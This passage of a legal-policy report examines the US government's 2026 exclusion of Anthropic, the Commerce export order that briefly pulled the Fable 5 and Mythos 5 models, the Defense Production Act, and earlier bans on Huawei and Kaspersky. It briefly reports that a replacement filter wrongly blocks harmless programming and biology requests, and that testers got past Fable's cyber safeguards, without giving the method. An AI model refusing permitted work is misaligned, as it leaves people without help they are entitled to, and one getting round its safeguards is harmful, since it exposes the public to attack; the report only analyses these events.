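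That last answer is incomplete because the rule she cited exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, and a prime contractor might argue that its Claude licence is one. The Pentagon could have dealt with this gap by writing a narrow term into its most important contracts, but the record does not show that it considered doing so.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away a protected interest. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to a company's reputation qualifies only if the company also loses a legal right or status. Lin found both, because the government had called Anthropic a danger to national security and had taken away its right to compete for federal work.

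Lin then weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government of giving notice. The risk was high because the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected it. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government argued that Anthropic could seek reconsideration or sue afterwards. A later challenge can be enough in an emergency, such as when the Treasury freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Lin found no such urgency here, since the Pentagon controlled when any new Claude model entered its systems.

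Her main precedent was the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 ruling that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and the unclassified evidence before labelling it a "Chinese military company". The court would not presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. The next day, Anthropic sent the judges in its own case a new decision, almost certainly this one.

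Five weeks later the D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim. Urgency may explain why a Chinese company was entitled to notice and an American one was not, because the *Hesai* rule allows the government to act first when it shows a specific need. Hegseth had made a formal finding of urgency, and judges are reluctant to overrule such a finding in wartime. But if a court accepts the finding without asking why a few weeks' notice would have done harm, an official can avoid the *Hesai* rule just by declaring the matter urgent.

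### Retaliation for speech

Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking publicly. Under the test Lin applied, the company had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. If the company showed all three, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

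The government first argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had allegedly pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with the gun-rights group because of its advocacy. The state argued that she was regulating business conduct. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the group's claim to proceed, because officials may not use their power over a speaker's business partners to suppress its views. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic similarly put pressure on the company's customers and suppliers.

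*Vullo* does not protect Anthropic's refusal itself. An agency may reject a supplier because it dislikes the supplier's terms, but it may not penalise the supplier for explaining them to the public. Lin therefore had to separate Anthropic's bargaining position from its public statements about that position, although both expressed the same views.

She relied on the government's words and conduct. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company became hostile "through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without raising a security concern, and its private talks with the company stayed polite. The Pentagon first threatened designation after the dispute became public.

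The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years but it acted only after the company rejected its terms, and that it kept negotiating after his public statement. Both points have some force. Lin thought the negotiations were equally consistent with retaliation, because officials could punish the company in public while working towards a deal in private. She also relied on the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, Anthropic's refusal of the contract term could not by itself explain the designation.

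Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they balance a speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that this test did not apply because the February bans went far beyond the government's own contracts, but added that Anthropic would win under it anyway. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

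The D.C. Circuit majority saw the dispute differently from Lin and rejected the retaliation claim. The April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), named Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms as the impetus for the designation, and the September opinion opens with that refusal. Lin found the restrictions lawful and harmless, which makes the company's criticism the most likely explanation for the designation. But if the restrictions themselves create the statutory risk, the Pentagon has a reason to act regardless of what the company said in public.

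### Where the two rulings conflict

The rulings overlap only partly. Lin judged three government actions, two of them far broader than anything the D.C. Circuit reviewed. On the constitutional claims, she could also consider sworn statements from Anthropic's executives, while a court reviewing an agency's decision relies mainly on the agency's own record.

The real conflicts between the rulings concern questions that do not depend on the definition of supply chain risk. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, so it is hard to see how one could be retaliation and the other not. The February posts announced a "Supply-Chain Risk" without naming a statute, so they relate equally to both designations. This weakens one possible defense of both rulings, that the posts tainted the Section 3252 designation in particular.

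The courts also disagree about urgency, since Lin found no reason to skip notice and the majority accepted one. They disagree about less intrusive measures too, even though the statutes use the same words on that point. The Pentagon may have given different explanations in the two records, but the events and the available alternatives were the same.

These rulings don't create a formal split between appeals courts, a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case, because Lin sits on a trial court. Her ruling binds the parties, but it isn't binding precedent even for other judges in California. The D.C. Circuit's ruling controls every future Section 4713 case, because they all go to that court.

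### What each ruling leaves in force

| | After the California ruling | After the D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Cannot use the Section 3252 designation, but may choose another supplier lawfully | May exclude Anthropic under Section 4713 and remove Claude from its systems |
| Defence contractors | Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity has no effect | May not use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work that the designation covers |
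| Civilian agencies | May not carry out Trump's directive, but may choose another supplier lawfully | The Pentagon's designation does not apply to their purchases |
| Contractors' private business | Free to use Claude and to trade with Anthropic | Still free |

The California case ended in a permanent injunction, and no further action had followed by mid-October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The article advises defence contractors to treat the Section 4713 designation as an active requirement and to check for indirect uses of Claude before signing any certification. But the Justice Department said in the California case that the directives did not stop contractors from using Claude for commercial customers or agencies other than the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley.

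Lin found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, had unlawfully issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, won on that claim because their steps looked provisional, but she still ruled against them on the speech and due process claims. The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve and two other bodies won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they had carried out the directive.

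Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's directive exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin held that citing purchasing statutes in passing did not establish this. She stopped agencies from carrying out the directive because it was retaliatory and denied the company due process. She did not hold that a president can never tell agencies to stop buying a product. An order in calmer language, with a documented security reason and a chance to reply, would be much harder to challenge.

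### A licence that forbids one use

Suppose a company sells the Army software that examines drone photographs for damage to roads and bridges. The software's licence forbids facial recognition, and the program blurs every face before an analyst sees the picture. The company explains both restrictions in its brochure. Two years later the Army wants to identify people in the photographs, the company refuses to remove the blur, and the Army starts a Section 4713 exclusion.

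Under the majority's reading, this case easily meets the definition. The company deliberately designed the program to deny a function, and the effect is certain because the program blurs every face. It doesn't matter that the company was open about this and had good reasons. The dispute would move to the other findings, and the Army would have to explain why excluding the company is necessary for national security and why it could not buy different software instead. A court as deferential to the Army as the majority was to the Pentagon would probably accept a short explanation.

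The company's best argument would rest on Katsas's wording. He described the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might block functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". The licence forbids facial recognition, so the blur blocks nothing that the contract authorises. That distinction could become an important limit on the ruling. But the word "deems" lets the department decide first what is authorised and necessary, and Anthropic's contract also forbade the two uses in dispute.

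If Henderson's view prevailed, the company would not be a supply chain risk. The Army received the product it ordered. It could negotiate, let the licence end or buy from someone else, but it could not use Section 4713 to remove the company from other contractors' Army work. The answer would change if the company promised not to add the blur and then secretly added it in an update, because that would be much closer to sabotage.

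The example also shows why a supplier might now prefer a purely contractual limit. If the program did not blur faces, the company would have changed nothing in the product, and the Army would have to base its case on a fear of future changes. Anthropic was partly in that position with Claude Gov and still lost, so a supplier that removes technical controls could still lose. Removing them would also leave the company unable to enforce its own terms.

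Many ordinary products have similar limits, such as programs that stop working when a subscription expires or too many people log in. Officials are unlikely to exclude a supplier for that, but under the majority's reading the definition would not prevent it.

### The outside briefs

Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one filed for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters came from both political camps and included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein filed his own brief. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the Pentagon.

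The Industry Trade Associations (2026), which include TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, represent many companies that sell to the government. In California, trade associations described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the government could treat their members the same way without "findings or process". Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that the designation would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers.

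After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the court had widened the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors more uncertain. CCIA's members have a commercial interest in a narrow definition, since many of them sell software with restrictions, but the concern follows directly from the majority's reasoning.

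The imbalance in the number of briefs is weak evidence of which side the law favors, because the government has its own lawyers and rarely needs outside help, while a company that agrees with the Pentagon gains little by telling the court so. The briefs' evidence of harm to other companies was more useful, and Lin cited it when she found that the government's actions would discourage speech. In April, before most of the briefs on the merits arrived, the D.C. Circuit panel called the financial harm "contained," and it did not change its conclusion afterwards.

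### What a rehearing could change

A rehearing needs the votes of a majority of the D.C. Circuit's active judges, which is six if all eleven seats are filled. Such rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the court let similar rulings stand. Anthropic has a more specific argument based on the *Hesai* decision, since one purpose of a rehearing is to keep the court's decisions consistent.

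If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment at once. Anthropic would not automatically return to Pentagon work, because the designation is Hegseth's decision and would still stand. The court refused to suspend it in April, so Anthropic would have to ask again. A rehearing alone would therefore not clear contractors to use Claude in covered work.

The outcome for Anthropic would depend on which argument the full court accepted. If the judges adopted Henderson's view of the definition, the Pentagon could not use Section 4713 against a supplier for restrictions the supplier openly declares. A ruling on retaliation would help Anthropic but leave the majority's broad definition available in the next case. If Anthropic won on notice, it could remain excluded at least until the Pentagon had heard its reply and decided again. In *Hesai* and two earlier cases,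 the D.C. Circuit found that the government had denied fair procedure but left the designation in place while officials reconsidered it.

If the court refuses a rehearing, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The California case could then become important. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, so its deadline there would have been around October 26 if the district court entered judgment on the day Lin ruled. If the government appealed, the Ninth Circuit could rule on retaliation and due process and create a split between appeals courts, which doesn't yet exist. If it didn't, it can no longer revive the Section 3252 designation or Hegseth's wider ban by appealing Lin's ruling.

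## Restricting a model's release and compelling a company to supply

A developer that the Pentagon excludes can still sell to customers the exclusion doesn't cover. The government has two powers that go further. It can use export controls to keep a model from foreigners, and in June 2026 its use of them stopped Anthropic from offering two models to anyone. It can also use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make a company supply the government. Hegseth threatened to do this in February but did not.

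### How an export rule can stop a product at home

Export control law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it inside the United States to a foreign person, broadly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The regulations treat this second kind, a "deemed export", as an export to that person's home country. A Texas company that shows a restricted chip design to an Indian engineer in its own office may therefore need the same licence as it would to email the design to India.

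BIS usually publishes a list of what needs a licence. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

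No such control on AI models was in force in early June 2026. The Biden administration had issued one in January 2025 that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Even that rule covered copying a model's weights, not sending questions to a model on the developer's servers.

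### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had filters to block dangerous cyber requests, while Mythos had fewer filters and was released only to a small group of vetted partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply and that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

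Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity; that explanation came from officials and the press. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's filters and obtained information that could help in cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said Amodei had declined a White House request to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who similarly said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. If these accounts are accurate, the administration used the order as a last resort.

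Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and that the software flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not stop attackers from finding them. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but cybersecurity experts who signed an open letter to Lutnick also said that other models could do this work.

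The government had more reason for concern than the Amazon report alone suggests, because Fable's safeguards were what kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute bypassed some of these safeguards within hours of access and said it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said no tester had yet found one, which is consistent with the institute's account, but a cautious official might not have wanted to wait until someone did.

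That concern does not explain why the order depended on nationality. An American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left every American user able to exploit the flaw. Commerce may have chosen nationality because export control was the fastest power available and applies only to foreigners.

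Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built Fable into their own products to find every tool that could call either model, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version. These companies also needed to check whether foreign staff or contractors could reach the models indirectly, for example through a coding assistant, and to record when they cut off access.

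### How Anthropic got the models back

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer had to know a Mythos user's nationality, only which organisation the user worked for. Lutnick could have included these exemptions in his first letter. Because he didn't, some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards needed a licence to work on the model until June 26.

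Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, trained in consultation with the government, that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions too, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

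Anthropic also committed to give officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. It isn't clear which commitments Commerce demanded and which Anthropic volunteered. Some continued existing work, since Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government in the weeks before launch.

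The repair addressed one known technique. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, expected this kind of settlement. But he warned in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent. If a new bypass appears, Commerce could send another letter.

Developers still have little idea what would prompt a restriction. The June 12 letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on June 16. Commerce does not appear to have published the Amazon report, its own assessment of the risk, or the standard by which it judged Fable unsafe and then safe. It also hasn't explained why it restricted only Anthropic's models. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale to rate bypasses by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily an attacker can use them, and how easy they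 are to find. The bypass Amazon found would apparently score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order's legal basis is much stronger for some transfers than for others. This table assumes that Commerce has validly controlled the model itself.

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in London | Yes |
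| A Canadian researcher without permanent residence works directly with the weights in San Francisco | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A hospital in Manchester sends questions to the model on a US server | Doubtful |
| A French student in Boston uses the chatbot | Doubtful |
| The model gives a foreign user information needed to build a controlled item | Possibly, but the export would be the answer, not the model |
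| A US citizen in Ohio uses the chatbot | No, though the order cost this user access too |

The third and fourth rows cover most of the foreign users the order was meant to stop. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a "release" has to reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or the code.

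Commerce's best reply is that a user can learn a lot about a model from its answers. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though an expert could work out the source code with enough effort. And because distillation takes so many questions, limits on volume would target it more closely than a ban on everyone.

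*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a narrower theory. Some answers, such as instructions for building a restricted cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology, which could justify controls on those answers. To justify blocking the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters cannot stop such answers, which the two sides dispute. Lutnick also applied his letter to the models, not to particular answers.

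In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The bill was still pending at the end of June. A court could take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, although legislators sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the June letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access. On his reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable available to the public and restricted only its foreign staff.

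### The findings Commerce needed

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and each requires its own finding. One is section 4817 of ECRA, which covers "emerging and foundational" technologies. It expressly allows Commerce to impose interim controls by letter, but only on technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security, and that process must include a public comment period. In 2018, BIS asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI. The government might rely on that request, but the list was broad and was drawn up before these models existed, so it is a weak basis for restricting two of them.

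The other ground is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence where it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give such a finding some factual basis, but say that using it to justify a worldwide requirement is unprecedented. The government could argue that a front company in a friendly country might pass its access on to China. That is a fair reason to look beyond the listed countries, but it hardly explains a ban on a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic has already hired and vetted.

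Mayer Brown describes a more orderly option that Commerce had. BIS could place models above a published technical threshold in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know whether its model needed a licence.

### Why no court ruled on the order

ECRA exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot use that Act to challenge Commerce's procedure or reasons. It can still claim that an official violated the Constitution or acted far outside the statute. The second claim is difficult because the Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), limited it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and defies a specific prohibition. Persuading a judge that Commerce misread the word "release" might not be enough.

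Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington; Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion had employees in Canada, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that Fable was "integral" to its platform. Among other claims, Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by ECRA. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

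Commerce's weak legal position gave Anthropic little protection on the evening of June 12. Each wilful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and Anthropic could not have obtained a ruling in 90 minutes. Even if it expected to win eventually, disabling the models was the safer choice.

### What the Defense Production Act can require

An export control letter can make a company stop supplying a product. To make a company start or continue supplying one, officials would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed early in the Korean War so that factories would fill military orders first. Its main powers could apply to an AI developer as follows.

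| Power | What officials may do | Main limit | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before others | Under Commerce's rules, the company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms | Serve the Pentagon first when computing power is short |
| Allocation | Direct how a company uses or distributes materials, services and facilities | To control the general market, the president must find the material scarce and critical, and find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious civilian hardship | Reserve data-centre capacity for defence work |
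| Information gathering | Demand reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony | The information must serve the Act's administration or enforcement, including studies of defence industry | Require a developer to report its safety tests |
| Financial support | Offer loans, purchases and purchase commitments | The company must agree, and Congress must provide the money | Pay for secure data centres |

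The Pentagon puts a priority rating on most of its contracts for equipment, and suppliers rarely object because they want the business. A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or 10 if the order has the highest rating. If Hegseth had issued a top-rated order at the meeting on February 24, Anthropic would have had until March 10 to answer, rather than February 27.

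A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, and those responsible face up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, but the risk of prison might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one could face much larger fines for contempt. The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract.

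The Act's provisions on priorities, allocation, financial support and information gathering are temporary. When Hegseth made his threat, they were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress usually renews them, but it has let them lapse before. Officials could use them in December 2026 only if Congress extended them past September. The current expiry date is in 50 U.S.C. 4564.

### The Biden administration's reporting order

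The government has used the DPA on AI developers once, to collect information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell Commerce about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce surveyed developers and in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

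Supporters argued that the government cannot plan its defences without knowing what the most capable models can do. Critics replied that Congress wrote the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise products sold mostly to civilians. Courts never settled the argument. The order required only disclosure, so a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model. But it required companies to provide information that they are only asked to share under the June 2026 review framework.

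### Could Hegseth have compelled Anthropic?

His threat could have meant three quite different orders: deliver the existing model, accept new contract terms, or retrain the model.

An order to deliver the existing model would have had the strongest legal basis. Commerce's rules cover services and technical information as well as physical goods, and Anthropic already sold Claude to the Pentagon. But such an order would have been useful only if Anthropic had stopped supplying the model, and in February the company was willing to go on selling under the existing terms.

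Demanding a copy of the weights would have been harder. Anthropic sells the use of its models, not the weights, so it could have argued that the weights are not something it supplies. The original Act allowed the government to requisition private property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

The Pentagon needed an order requiring the company to accept new terms, since the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. The government could have argued that the Act lets the president require a company to accept any contract he considers necessary for national defence, and that a contract includes its terms. Otherwise a supplier could evade the Act by offering to sell only on terms the military could never accept.

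Anthropic would have answered that the Act decides whose order comes first, not what the buyer may do with the product. Commerce's rule on regular terms supports this, since Anthropic's usage policy applied to its customers generally. The Pentagon could have replied that the terms were negotiable, because Anthropic adjusted that policy for government users. But Anthropic had never given up the two limits for the Pentagon, so it probably had the better argument on those under the existing rules. Commerce could have tried to change the rules, and a court would then have had to decide how far the statute itself reaches.

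Retraining Claude to carry out tasks it now refuses would have been the hardest to compel. The government has used the Defense Production Act to obtain products made to its own specification. In the 1960s it had chemical companies make Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, to a military formula, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). In 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. But the chemical companies already made herbicides, and General Motors had begun working on ventilators before the order, so neither case tested what happens when a company objects to the product itself.

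Anthropic could have argued that a retrained Claude was a new product it did not supply. It could also have argued that forcing it to change the model's outputs violated its freedom of speech, though the law on that is unsettled. The practical difficulty is greater than the legal one, because training a model takes judgment at every stage and officials would struggle to tell whether reluctant engineers had done it well.

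### Can a supplier be both dangerous and essential?

Hegseth's two threats can be reconciled, although Anthropic called them contradictory, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts. If only one company made a vital drug and threatened to withhold it, a government could sensibly order delivery now and look for another source. Hegseth also presented the threats as alternatives, and a negotiator can threaten two things without intending to do both.

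The contradiction is harder to avoid once officials have to justify either measure. To exclude Anthropic, Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, yet days earlier he had threatened to compel the company to supply its model. He could reasonably have answered that compulsion would not work because he could not trust a model made under protest, but that would have meant his threat offered no real solution.

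The Pentagon eventually relied on the fear of hidden sabotage in a future model, which is a far better reason to exclude Anthropic than to compel it to supply Claude. Compulsion would have increased that risk by giving a resentful company more work to do on the system. An order to keep supplying Claude would have directly addressed a different fear, that Anthropic would cut off service.

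## How exclusions worked against foreign suppliers of telecoms, software and drones

Before its dispute with Anthropic, the US government excluded mostly Chinese and Russian suppliers. It feared that their home governments could use the companies' products to spy on Americans or disrupt American systems, or that the companies were helping to equip a rival's armed forces.

| | Huawei and ZTE | Kaspersky | Xiaomi and Luokung | DJI and Hesai |
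|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Network equipment | Antivirus software | Phones; digital maps | Drones; laser sensors |
| Alleged danger | Spying on or disrupting networks | A Russian route into federal computers | Links to China's military | Links to China's military |
| Evidence published | A congressional report with a classified annex | Hearings on company ties and Russian law | An award, investment plans and business with state bodies | For DJI, state subsidies, with an important section redacted |
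| Legal instrument | Section 889 and a communications regulator's list | A directive, a statute and a Commerce order | A Pentagon list and an investment ban | The successor to that list |
| Reach beyond government purchases | Contractors' own use; sales of new models | All US sales | American investors | For DJI, sales of new models |
| Courts | Upheld | Upheld the statute | Blocked both listings | Each company won one argument |
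| Result | 53 of 126 replacement projects finished by June 2026 | Left the US market in 2024 | Escaped the investment ban | Both still listed; DJI still leads its market |

### Huawei, ZTE and the two parts of Section 889

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make equipment for phone and internet networks. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee reported that they had not properly answered its questions about their ties to the Chinese state. The public report did not prove that either company had spied through its equipment, and the committee kept some of its evidence in a classified annex. The case for exclusion depended largely on what China could make the companies do later. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

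Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018 as part of the annual defence act. Part A, which took effect on August 13, 2019, bars agencies from buying systems in which equipment from Huawei, ZTE or three Chinese makers of cameras and radios is an essential component. The Pentagon can also extend the ban to other companies that it "reasonably believes" the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to, as DoD, GSA, and NASA (2020) explained in the implementing rule.

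Part B took effect a year later and bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment in its own systems. The ban applies "regardless of whether that usage is in performance of work under a Federal contract", according to *Long Awaited, Controversial NDAA Section 889 Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A caterer that serves soldiers on an Army base and uses Huawei routers in its own chain of cafés would have to replace the routers or give up its Army contract.

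Part B has limits. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Pre-Publishes 2019 NDAA Section 889(a)(1)(B) Interim Rule* noted that contractors did not have to pass the ban on to subcontractors, and that the rule covered only the company making the offer, not its affiliates. Officials still expected it to cost $11 billion in the first year and just over $2 billion in each later year, according to Nextgov's *Cutting Chinese Suppliers from Government Supply Chains Will Cost Billions Every Year* (2020). Steptoe's *Interim Rule Implements Section 889 Ban on Contractors Using Technologies* put the first year at $12 billion or more. These were forecasts, and nobody appears to have published what contractors actually spent.

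The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and radio devices, extended the restrictions to companies with no federal contracts. In 2020 it barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment. In March 2021 it published its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, and in November 2022 it stopped approving new models from both companies. Companies need that approval to sell a new radio device in the United States. Customers could keep the equipment they already had.

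In February 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected Huawei's claim that Section 889 punished it without a trial, and in June 2021 the Fifth Circuit rejected its challenge to the subsidy rule.

### Replacing equipment in rural networks

Many small rural carriers had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap. In March 2020 Congress promised to reimburse them for replacing it, but provided only $1.9 billion. That covered 38% of the carriers' approved estimates, which came to $4.98 billion according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. The FCC had repaid the loan by September 2026 with the proceeds of a radio frequency auction, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports.

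Full funding sped up the work considerably. By June 2026 carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as finished, up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the deadline for most of them had passed on May 8, more than six years after Congress ordered the replacement, and the FCC had to grant most of the rest an extension. It had approved claims for $1.49 billion, about 30% of the estimated cost.

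Carriers also faced obstacles other than money. Of the 80 status reports they filed in the spring, about 35% mentioned trouble getting new equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or site access. The first three problems had all become more common since the previous report, probably in part because so many carriers were trying to finish at once.

The number of finished projects shows how much equipment carriers have removed, but it is a poor measure of how much safer the networks are. The security gain depends on whether China would have used the equipment and how secure the replacements are. The delay also weakens the security argument somewhat, since officials who considered the equipment an urgent danger left much of it in use for years.

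### Kaspersky's removal from federal computers

Kaspersky, a Russian company, sold one of the world's most popular antivirus programs. Antivirus software can read nearly everything on a computer, and it regularly downloads updates from its maker. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered most civilian agencies to begin removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. The department gave the company about two months to respond and made its final decision in December.

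Officials publicly gave three reasons: some Kaspersky executives had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the state demand the company's help or intercept its traffic, and antivirus software had unusually broad access to the computers it ran on. One expert told Congress that Russia could exploit the software even without the company's willing cooperation. Kaspersky Lab (2018) replied in its lawsuit that department officials had testified there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

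In December 2017, before the department's procedure had finished, Congress banned all federal use of Kaspersky products starting October 1, 2018. This made the company's lawsuit against the department pointless, because the statute would have kept its products out even if a court had cancelled the order.

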